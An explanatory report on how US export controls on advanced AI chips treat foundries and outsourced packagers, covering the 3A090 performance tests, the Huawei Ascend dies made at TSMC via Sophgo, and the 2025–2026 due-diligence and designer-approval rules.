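# Outsourced packaging firms as checkpoints in US export controls on advanced AI chips

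## How chips are packaged and how the US controls AI chips

Outsourced packaging firms assemble, package and test computer chips that other companies design and manufacture. Since January 2025 they have also had a part in US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI). That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under this rule, an advanced logic chip leaving a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs) or a packager counts as a restricted AI chip unless the exporter can show otherwise. One way to do so is with a statement about the finished product from a government-approved packager. BIS regulations call a packager an "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"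 (OSAT) company.

### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs AI accelerators such as the H200 but owns no chip factory, so it sends the circuit layout to a foundry, in this case TSMC of Taiwan. Over several months, the foundry builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. Each wafer holds many copies of the same circuit, roughly sixty for a processor as large as the H200's, and each copy is called a die once it is cut from the wafer. The foundry holds the wafer during this work and normally owns it too, while the customer keeps ownership of the design.

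A bare die is fragile and cannot connect to a circuit board. Packaging protects it, provides connections and lets heat escape. In most AI accelerators, it also joins the processor to its memory. Technicians place one or more processor dies on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring often made of silicon. They set stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the dies. These stacks come from other manufacturers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Technicians then mount the assembly on a base that fits a circuit board. An H200 holds one processor die and six stacks of HBM. Several newer accelerators hold two or more processor dies that work together as one chip.

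TSMC does much of this packaging itself. For other products, or for some of the steps, the wafers go to a packager. The designer has usually bought the wafers by then, and often supplies the memory too, so it pays the packager for a service and the packager does not own the goods it holds. The packager or a specialist test house then does the final testing. The testers measure how fast each chip runs, and faulty or unwanted parts of the processor can be permanently disabled at this stage. The finished chips are then shipped to whatever address the designer gives, commonly that of a company that builds servers and sells them to a data center operator.

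The largest packager is ASE Technology Holding of Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Its subsidiary SPIL, a former rival that came under the holding company in 2018, packages many AI and other high-performance chips. Amkor Technology, the second largest, has its head office in Arizona and most of its factories in Asia. All three work for many chip designers and know details that a foundry may never learn, such as how many dies go into a package and whether it includes memory.

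### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An accelerator can go from a Taiwanese foundry to a Taiwanese packager and on to a buyer in Asia without ever entering the United States. US law reaches it through the foreign direct product rule, which brings certain foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction because of the technology used to make them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary table, an advanced chip can qualify in either of two ways:

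- The chip is the immediate product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to US export regulations.
- The chip comes from a plant that is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that has a "major component" which is.

A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A packager's testing equipment can therefore bring a chip under US jurisdiction, just as a foundry's machines can. In its January 2025 rule, BIS judged that a manufacturer would find it extremely challenging to make a chip that exceeds the performance limits without US technology, software and tools, so US jurisdiction is very hard to avoid in practice.

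Whether a foreign-made product under US jurisdiction needs a license depends on its classification, destination, end user and end use (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). When a license is required, the exporter must apply to BIS and get permission before the goods move. License requirements can apply to shipments out of the United States, shipments between two foreign countries (reexports) and transfers within one foreign country. BIS also publishes its review policy for different kinds of application, such as a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", in which officials weigh each application on its facts.

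The list of destinations has changed several times. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to almost any destination, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce it. A new interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and restores the earlier license requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These are US lists of countries of concern, and D:5, the arms-embargo group, includes China. The new rule also extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, meaning delivery to a buyer or country that the rules forbid. Qualifying buyers in those five countries are exempt if their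 headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips now has worldwide scope, whereas in 2024 it still depended mainly on countries of concern and on companies based in them.

### What 3A090.a covers

BIS classifies sensitive goods by code. Code 3A090 covers high-performance chips, and its first paragraph, 3A090.a, covers the most powerful of them. The text appears in a February 2025 correction to the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A chip falls under 3A090.a if it has either:

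- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The two measures are:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. Data sheets conventionally count this as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. The formula's result is therefore the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including the bit length makes different modes of the same chip comparable, since a processor can often handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The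 total includes every processing unit on the chip. The applicable die area is the area of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries adopted at around the 16-nanometre generation.

Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,824. The processor die measures 814 square millimetres, so the performance density is about 19.4. Both figures are more than three times their limits, and the TPP alone would put the chip in 3A090.a.

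The second test matters for smaller chips. Without it, a designer could divide a large processor into several products, each with a TPP under 4,800, and a buyer could fill a data center with them. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that current lithography machines can print in one exposure, has a performance density of about 5.92. A smaller chip with the same performance per square millimetre therefore meets the density test too. To stay out of 3A090.a, a chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 needs a die area of more than 270 square millimetres.

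Paragraph 3A090.b covers a band of weaker chips, and 3A090.c covers HBM sold separately. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800 are exempt, which spares many graphics processors for games. Besides graphics processors, the entry names neural processors, reprogrammable chips and custom-built chips, so it can cover chips from little-known designers as well as Nvidia's.

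### The controls of 2022 and 2023, and the opening of 2026

The performance limits date from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the first of the current series of rules. The bureau required licenses to export chips above a set performance, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to China. Americans also needed a license to support the development or production of certain chips in China, even if no American goods were involved. At that time, 3A090 covered only chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800, versions of its accelerators with slower links, in China.

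BIS concluded that chips outside the limits could train AI models nearly as well as those inside them. In October 2023 it replaced the old test with the present paragraphs .a and .b, which do not consider link speed (Federal Register, 2023). BIS also extended the license requirement from China to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added 13 Chinese chip developers to the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need special permission. As the trade-law summary *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes, applications for 22 arms-embargoed countries and Macau now faced a presumption of denial. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in those places needed a license wherever they took delivery, so a Chinese company could not avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in another country.

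The US has since loosened the policy for some chips. The January 2026 revision, published in the Federal Register (2026), moved certain exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It applies to chips that were already on sale in the United States and have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. It remains a 3A090.a chip and still needs a license, but exporters now have a better chance of getting one.

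To qualify for the easier policy, the exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that the sale will not divert foundry capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also conduct tests there on a sample from every shipment to confirm the performance stated in the application. Unlike a foundry, the laboratory can run the finished chip and measure its performance. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a packager in Taiwan cannot use it to ship directly to a Chinese customer. Sales to Chinese companies' operations in third countries also remain under the presumption of denial.

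An executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). BIS's press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), therefore refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips". These are the same chips as before. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still write "AI".

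### Why a foundry cannot tell from the die

The limits in 3A090.a apply to a chip's performance, but a foundry that only makes wafers never handles the finished chip. Suppose a customer orders a die with a TPP of 1,500, which is below every TPP limit in paragraphs .a and .b, whatever the die's size. If a packager later puts four of these dies, unmodified, into one package, their combined TPP is 6,000 and the product is a 3A090.a chip.

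The same die can also end up in very different products. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, uses the same basic die as the H200 with much of the computing circuitry switched off. At about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, it has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of 2.9, just under the limits of 3A090.b. (The US government nevertheless told Nvidia in April 2025 that it would need a license to export the H20 to China.) Someone who knew only the area and manufacturing process of the two dies could not tell the products apart.

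BIS had tried to help foundries in October 2023 with a list of red flags. One of them told manufacturers to suspect a controlled chip if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors together with HBM, whatever the customer said about its performance. A foundry that encountered this red flag had to make inquiries and, if doubts remained, ask BIS for advice or apply for a license. In the January 2025 rule, BIS explained why this fell short. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the limits of 3A090, and the red flag did not cover those. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire a packager to build it into something more powerful. The danger was known by then, because dies that TSMC had made for another customer had turned up in Huawei's AI processors.

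Keeping the packaging in-house does not fully solve the problem. Contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and even with permission, working out a chip's performance from the file is hard. The foundry then has to rely on the customer's own description of the chip, and a customer who wants to evade the controls has a strong incentive to misrepresent it. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, likewise found that foundries had faced substantial difficulty in detecting such misrepresentations.

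BIS therefore chose two properties that companies in the supply chain could check for themselves. These are the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows because it runs it, and the number of transistors in the finished package. Transistor count is only a rough measure of computing performance, since two chips with the same number of transistors can differ widely in speed. But the foundry knows what each die contains and the packager knows which dies went into the package, so together they can work out the count without relying on the customer's word.

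## The Huawei chips made at TSMC and what they showed about packaging

Sophgo, a Beijing chip designer, ordered the dies later found in Huawei's Ascend AI processors. TSMC made Ascend chips for Huawei until 2020, when the United States barred foundries that use US technology from supplying the company without a license. Huawei released a new model, the Ascend 910B, in 2022. The origin of its dies became public in 2024, after an outside laboratory took one of the processors apart.

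### The teardown and TSMC's response

The laboratory was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes apart electronic products and analyses their components. Its report of 9 October 2024 covered an Ascend 910B from a Huawei AI training card, according to Asia Times. The chip contained a die made by TSMC. The news came out on 22 October in Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), which relied on people who knew of the unpublished report.

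By then TSMC had already acted, according to a Taiwanese official cited in *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024), an AFP report published by Fortune. The official said TSMC discovered on 11 October that chips made for one customer had reached Huawei, then stopped shipments to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese governments. Taiwan's economics ministry, which did not know the customer's name, called it an old client that had worked with TSMC since before the 2020 restrictions.

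In a Reuters report that The Edge Malaysia carried on 27 October, two people familiar with the matter said the customer was Sophgo. They said it had ordered chips matching the one in the Ascend 910B. Reuters could not determine how the die got from Sophgo to Huawei. Sophgo denied ever having a business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect.

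Sophgo had an obvious reason to be a TSMC customer. According to Data Center Dynamics' *China-based Sophgo implicated in TSMC Huawei chip row*, Micree Zhan founded Sophgo in 2019, indirectly owns more than 20 percent of it, and also co-founded Bitmain, the largest designer of bitcoin-mining chips.

Later teardowns of Huawei's next model, the Ascend 910C, strengthened the physical evidence. The 910C combines two of the 910B's processor dies in one package. TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples, together with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC did not dispute this, but said the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and not a more recent product, as Notebookcheck reported. It is therefore well established that TSMC made the dies. The public evidence for the link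 to Sophgo is weaker, consisting mainly of Reuters' unnamed sources and the US government's later decision to blacklist the company.

### How many dies TSMC delivered

TSMC has not published how many Huawei dies it made, so outsiders have had to estimate. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from March 2025, gives the lowest estimate. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them.

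Two higher estimates followed in April. In *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, a Reuters report published by the South China Morning Post, Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND estimated that nearly 3 million dies matched Sophgo's design and had probably gone to Huawei. The report did not explain his method. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) put the number at 2.9 million. The three work with SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and credit their production figures to its in-house model of the data center market. They also reported that Huawei bought the wafers through Sophgo for about $500 million.

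The die's size allows a rough check on these numbers. CSIS gives its area as 665.61 square millimetres and calculates that about 80 fit on a wafer. At that rate, 2.9 million dies would take about 36,000 wafers if every die worked, and more if some were defective. Outside estimates put TSMC's price for a 7-nanometre wafer, the kind used here, at around $10,000. For $500 million, Huawei could have bought about 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. A yield of a little over 70 percent would give 2.9 million working dies. That yield is plausible for a die this large, so the SemiAnalysis figures are at least consistent with each other. They are also consistent with the officials' figure of "more than 2 million", which is only a minimum.

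The number of processors the dies could supply depends on the model, because the 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two. Patel and colleagues calculated that 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The CSIS report started from 2 million dies, enough for 1 million 910Cs before losses. Industry sources told CSIS that only about three quarters of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave about 750,000. Nvidia reportedly shipped about a million H20 chips to China in 2024, so even the lower estimate is a large supply.

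### Where the dies were packaged

No public source names the company that packaged the chips. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024), which summarises a report by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, gives the most specific account of where they were packaged. Anonymous people in the industry told TechNews that intermediaries ordered the chips for Huawei and had them shipped to China, where they were "split" and then packaged into AI processors. Splitting probably means cutting the wafers into dies. If so, TSMC shipped whole wafers and never handled separate dies or finished processors.

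The timing also suggests that the dies were packaged after they left TSMC. TSMC stopped shipping in October 2024, but Huawei was still turning its stock into processors in 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, called this stock a "die bank" and expected it to last up to nine months beyond September 2025. They wrote that the same die could go into either the 910B or the 910C, so Huawei could decide long after delivery whether to use a die alone or pair it with another. TSMC could not have known what the finished package would contain when it shipped the dies, because in many cases Huawei may not have decided yet.

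Someone other than TSMC very likely did the packaging, and it probably happened in China, though the claim about location depends on anonymous accounts.

### Why Red Flag 19 was hard to apply

Red Flag 19, the 50-billion-transistor warning from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in October 2023, was meant for such orders. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* dates Huawei's purchases to 2024, after the warning took effect. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* gives the full wording. The warning applied only if the chip met the conditions on transistor count and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the manufacturer knew that it was producing the chip at a plant that makes advanced chips and that the customer was headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

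Sophgo's order clearly met the conditions on the plant and the customer. TSMC could have checked the transistor count using the guidance's method of multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. For the Ascend die, this gives about 60 billion transistors. The method tends to overstate the count, so BIS also allowed foundries to estimate it from the design file, the detailed layout that a customer sends for manufacture.

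The HBM condition was the difficult one because a foundry that ships bare wafers never handles the memory. An engineer might have guessed from the layout that a die used HBM, since HBM requires wide memory connections along the die's edges. But the engineer would have had to study the design file, which the customer's contract might forbid.

Packages with several dies caused a further problem. A foundry had to add up the transistors in all the dies it made for one package only if it knew they would be packaged together, and it did not have to count dies from other manufacturers. If two foundries each supplied a die with 40 billion transistors, the package would hold 80 billion, but neither foundry's count would reach 50 billion.

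The general rules on customer statements widened the gap. When there is no red flag, an exporter may rely on what the customer tells it without verifying it. The guidance does forbid "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding information that would normally reach the company, but a foundry that only sells wafers does not normally receive packaging details. If the customer did not mention the memory, the foundry could therefore lack the one fact that would have obliged it to investigate.

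TSMC may still have had other grounds for suspicion. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* accepts that a foundry cannot tell who originally developed a design, but argues that such a large and expensive die should have raised alarms when it came from a little-known affiliate of a bitcoin mining company. An older red flag in the BIS guidance covers products that do not fit the buyer's line of business, though whether it applied here is debatable. An order for a large AI die was unusual for a company of Sophgo's size, but it fitted the group's stated ambitions. According to the Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia, a Taiwanese research institute described Bitmain in August 2024 as aiming to challenge Nvidia and AMD in AI chips.

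### The companies added to the Entity List

BIS responded on 15 January 2025 with two rules. One was the foundry due diligence rule. The other, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), blacklisted 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore:

- **Companies using the name Sophgo or Sophon:** Sophgo Technologies Ltd., Sophon Technology (Beijing), Fujian Sophon, Qingdao Sophgo, Wuhan Suanneng (also known as Wuhan Sophgo), Wuxi Suanneng (also known as Wuxi Sophgo), Xiamen Sophgo and, in Singapore, Sophgo Technologies Pte. Ltd.
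- **Other companies in China:** Chengdu Suanze, Fujian Suanxin, Jiangsu Suanxin, Shanghai Suanhu, Suanli (Fujian), Tianjin Shunhua and Quliang Electronics.
- **The other company in Singapore:** PowerAir Pte. Ltd.

Exporters now need a license to send these companies anything under US jurisdiction, including foreign-made goods produced with US technology, and should expect a refusal. A foundry in Taiwan therefore cannot supply Sophgo without a license, even if the chips are well below the limits of 3A090.

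BIS listed all 16 on the same grounds: they had supported the development of advanced chips that help China build weapons and surveillance systems, they supplied Chinese public security agencies, and they posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". BIS did not state that any of them had passed dies to Huawei, or describe the part each one had played. Quliang, a packaging and testing company in Fujian province, is a natural candidate for the missing packager because it appears on a list made up largely of Sophgo companies, but BIS has published nothing that connects it to the Ascend dies.

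### How far the case supports BIS's reasons

In the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), presented the foundry rule as a way to hold foundries responsible for verifying that their chips were not being diverted. BIS named neither Sophgo nor Huawei in its written reasons for the rule. It cited "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and concluded that the risk of a designer misrepresenting a chip was "not hypothetical". The Ascend dies are the best-known example of what BIS had in mind, but they support some of its reasons much better than others.

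The Ascend die seems to have exceeded the performance limits by itself, so it was probably not one of the under-threshold dies that BIS feared a packager would build into something stronger. Patel and colleagues put the speed of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, at 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is about 781 trillion for each processor and 391 trillion for each of its two dies. Multiplying 391 by 16 gives a TPP of about 6,250 per die, well above the 3A090.a limit of 4,800. If that is right, TSMC needed a license to send the dies to any company in China, including Sophgo, whether or not they went on to Huawei.

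The case fits BIS's concern about misrepresentation better, but the evidence is again incomplete because what Sophgo told TSMC about the die's performance is not public. Sophgo may have given a false description, or TSMC may have asked too few questions. According to Data Center Dynamics, press reports at the time did not suggest that TSMC had broken the rules on purpose.

A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the limits, and anyone can check this against products on sale without relying on the Huawei case. Nvidia's L4, a small data center processor, has about 36 billion transistors. It performs about 121 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 1,936. Its die is about 294 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.6. Both figures meet the second test in 3A090.a. With so few transistors and ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM,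 the L4 would have met neither the transistor condition nor the HBM condition of Red Flag 19.

BIS offered less support for its point about contracts that bar the foundry from examining the design file, because it did not say how common such terms are. It is unknown whether TSMC's contract with Sophgo included such a term.

BIS relies on packagers because they have the information that TSMC lacked. But whoever packaged the Ascend dies was working on a Huawei product, probably in China, and had a strong reason to hide that from a foundry, so asking for a statement would not have helped. BIS therefore accepts statements from outside packagers only if it has vetted them.

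## Which chips are presumed to be controlled, and when the designer's status clears them

Before the January 2025 rule, foundries could rely on a customer's description of an advanced logic chip if they saw no red flags. Foundries and packagers must now start from the legal presumption, set out in Note 1 to 3A090.a, that such a chip is a restricted data center chip.

### Which chips the presumption covers

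The presumption covers any "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit". In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined this as a logic chip that meets either of two conditions:

- The foundry made it with a process at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below.
- It has non-planar transistors.

Logic chips process data, while memory chips store it. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. The 16/14-nanometre node has two numbers because TSMC called its version 16-nanometre and Samsung called its own 14-nanometre. Most chips that meet either the node condition or the transistor condition meet both. One exception is Intel's 22-nanometre process, which began using non-planar transistors in 2011. A logic chip made that way falls under the presumption even though its node is older than the cut-off.

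Both conditions apply regardless of a chip's computing speed. Apple's processor for the 2016 iPhone 7 meets both, since it has 3.3 billion transistors and is made on TSMC's 16-nanometre process. So do nearly all recent processors for phones and laptops. BIS acknowledged that its definition could capture a "substantial number of low-risk transactions" and provided the three routes described below so that these could go ahead.

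A foundry or packager must presume that any chip meeting the definition falls under 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centers. Without the presumption about data centers, a customer could easily escape the rule by calling its product a graphics chip for games and claiming the exemption for slower chips not meant for data centers.

### Who must apply it

Only foundries and outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) companies must apply the presumption. The legal definition of an OSAT company, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff summarises it, includes testing as well as assembly and packaging. An independent test house can therefore count as an OSAT company even if it never packages a chip.

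Everyone else classifies a chip by its actual performance. If a foundry ships a chip with a TPP of 400 to its designer, the foundry must initially presume it is a 3A090.a chip. When the designer sells the same chip to a distributor, the designer can use the actual TPP, which puts the chip outside 3A090.

The presumption also does not apply to products that BIS classifies under 4A090, 4A003.z, 4A004.z or 4A005.z, which cover computers and related equipment that contain advanced chips, such as servers. These products have their own controls, so a server full of H200s is still regulated. BIS expected the new rule to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or packager.

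### What happens if the presumption stands

If the exporter cannot overcome the presumption, it must apply for a license wherever 3A090.a chips need one, or find a license exception that fits, even if the chip is much slower. BIS estimated that the January rule would lead to 375 more license applications a year.

One such exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, allows shipments to private companies for developing, producing or storing chips, provided that the recipient is outside Macau and Country Group D:5 and has no headquarters or ultimate parent there. The January rule limited its use for 3A090.a chips to those from approved or authorized designers, so a designer's status can help even when its chip is a powerful AI processor. Nvidia is an approved designer, but it cannot truthfully state that the H200 is below the limits, so the presumption stands. The foundry can still use the exception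 to send H200 dies to an eligible packager without an individual license. The November 2026 rule keeps this exception, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The three routes

Note 1, as the Bureau of Industry and Security published it in the February 2025 correction, offers three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **Designer route (paragraph a):** an approved or authorized designer provides a data sheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it is outside 3A090.a.
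- **Foundry-packaging route (paragraph b):** the foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and attests that the package is below a transistor limit, which is 30 billion in 2026.
- **Approved-packager route (paragraph c):** a packager on a government list packages the chip and attests to the same limit.

A foundry needs only one valid statement, from either an approved packager or the designer. Statements from anyone else, including the end user, do not count.

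The February text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Paragraph d is meant to describe the chips that are still presumed to be controlled when no approved designer has vouched for them. As printed, it applies that presumption to chips in packages with *fewer* than 30 billion transistors, which contradicts paragraphs b and c. BIS's explanation of the January rule applies it to packages that *exceed* the limit, which is the only reading under which the three routes make sense.

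### Approved designers

BIS published its first list of approved designers with the January rule. The list has 33 names, 26 of them American companies or American subsidiaries. The other seven are Infineon of Germany, NXP of the Netherlands, Nokia of Finland, Mitsubishi and Sony of Japan, and MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan. The list includes the leading designers of AI chips, such as Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google's parent Alphabet, but also Boeing, Tesla and the payments company Block, which designs chips for bitcoin mining. No South Korean company is on it, although Samsung designs phone processors and the start-ups Rebellions and FuriosaAI design AI accelerators.

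The End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from several US agencies, chose the companies. It considered their export compliance records, the location of their headquarters, any doubts about who owned them and whether they had a long history of buying advanced chips. That last criterion favours established companies over start-ups.

Other designers can apply by asking BIS for an advisory opinion and supplying information about their ownership and record-keeping. A company is ineligible if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reasoned that such companies could come under "significant pressure" to give foundries false information. An eligible company risks little by applying, because a refusal creates no new license requirement and does not prevent a later application. Once on the list, a designer must promptly report any material change in its circumstances,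 and BIS can suspend or revoke its status.

The designer route has no transistor limit, because the designer states the chip's performance directly. This matters for large chips that are not AI accelerators. Apple's M3 Max, a 2023 laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, about three times the limit for the two packaging routes, but its TPP is well below 1,600. Apple can clear it with a data sheet, although neither TSMC nor a packager could clear it by counting transistors.

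This route's weakness is that the foundry again relies on what its customer tells it. BIS expects foundries to keep checking their customers, including on technical matters, but the protection comes mostly from the government's vetting of the designer.

### Authorized designers

Most chip designers are not on the list. To avoid stopping their orders while they applied, BIS created a second status that does not require prior approval. A company is an authorized designer if it meets all of these conditions:

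- It has its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5.
- It is not located in Macau or a D:5 country.
- It does not have an ultimate parent with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
- It has agreed to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry must report to BIS.

Groups A:1 and A:5 consist largely of US allies and partners, including Germany, Japan and South Korea. BIS argued that companies there are less likely to misrepresent their chips, because many of these governments take part in international export control agreements or have their own interest in preventing diversion. It also noted that designers there and in Taiwan provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue. The status therefore allowed most of the industry's orders to proceed without a license.

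However, the condition on the ultimate parent concerns where a company is headquartered, and an individual has no headquarters. A Taiwanese designer owned personally by a Chinese investor would therefore seem to meet the written test. BIS has to rely on the foundry's inquiries and reports to expose such an arrangement.

The foundry must report to BIS every quarter on its authorized designers. The first report covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and was due on 31 May. Later reports are due about a month after each quarter ends. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and describes the chips that fall under 3A090.a or are presumed to under Note 1, including each chip's product name, model number if known and quantity sold. The foundry does not have to report on sales to approved designers. BIS placed this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while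 there are far more designers and packagers.

A customer-vetting form accompanies the report. The foundry uses it to check three things:

- whether the designer is a legitimate business,
- whether the designer or any other party to the transaction appears on the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties, and
- whether there are general warning signs, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a party that seems to be paying too much.

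A "yes" to any question is a red flag unless the foundry can resolve it, and the foundry must investigate before it goes ahead. BIS called the questions good practice but said they were not a complete set of checks. It estimated that the rule's new requests and reports would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes each. That is very little time to find out who is behind an unfamiliar company, so a foundry that only completes the form is unlikely to uncover a well-prepared front company.

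### The deadline of 31 December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended authorized status to be temporary. Under the original rule, a designer could keep it after 13 April 2026 only by applying to become an approved designer, and would then lose it 180 days after applying. On 7 April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April deadline to 31 December 2026. BIS said that designers needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process their applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers.

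The extension replaced the date wherever it appeared in Note 1 and left the 180-day limit unchanged. The published summaries of the November 2026 rule do not mention a change to either, so both appear to remain in effect.

The 180-day period is less clear for designers that apply early. Under Note 1, it starts when the company submits its application, so a designer that applies on 31 December 2026 would keep its status until 29 June 2027. For a designer that applies on 1 June 2026, the period would end on 28 November. Read literally, Note 1 would leave that designer without authorized status on 1 January 2027 if its application were still pending, even though it had applied seven months earlier.

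BIS's summary of the extension suggests a more generous reading. It gives 31 December as the deadline for applications, "after which time, applicants may be considered authorized IC designers for 180 days". On that reading, everyone with a pending application would have until 29 June 2027. But the summary also treats that deadline as final, whereas Note 1 seems to let a designer apply later and regain the status for 180 days. A designer that depends on this route has good reason to ask BIS which version applies.

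An authorized designer can use the designer route for 180 days, after which it needs approved status. Without BIS approval, its foundry must rely on one of the two packaging routes, which do not cover chips above the transistor limit. BIS described approval as the "main way" to be exempt once authorized status ends.

### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the routes

Under the January rule, a designer's location mattered only on the designer route. The two packaging routes depended on who packaged the chip and how many transistors it contained, so a designer from any country, including China, could use them.

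*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ended this on 19 November 2026. According to the BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Most of it concerns remote use of chips in foreign data centers, but it also amends the presumption. BIS said in its summary that the change would reduce the ways to overcome the presumption for designers "located in destinations which face a license requirement for SI chips", meaning AI chips.

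The Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times describes the change in more detail, in a report by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Paragraphs b and c no longer apply if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, in one of these places:

- a country in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil

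These companies can use only the designer route. Morrison Foerster reports that the change depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered, and that it affects only designers that are neither approved nor authorized.

The exception for authorized designers could matter, for example, to a Japanese designer with a Singaporean parent. It can be authorized because authorization excludes only designers with parents in Macau or D:5 countries. While it keeps that status, it should keep all three routes to overcoming the presumption. If the status lapses before BIS approves the designer, its Singaporean parent would make it ineligible for both packaging routes, leaving it no way to overcome the presumption.

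American ownership appears to help designers less. The exemption for American-owned buyers in the five newly added countries depends on who receives the chip, and neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's describes a similar exemption based on who designed it. An unapproved design company in Singapore with an American parent could therefore still receive chips under the exemption, but it would seem unable to use the packaging routes.

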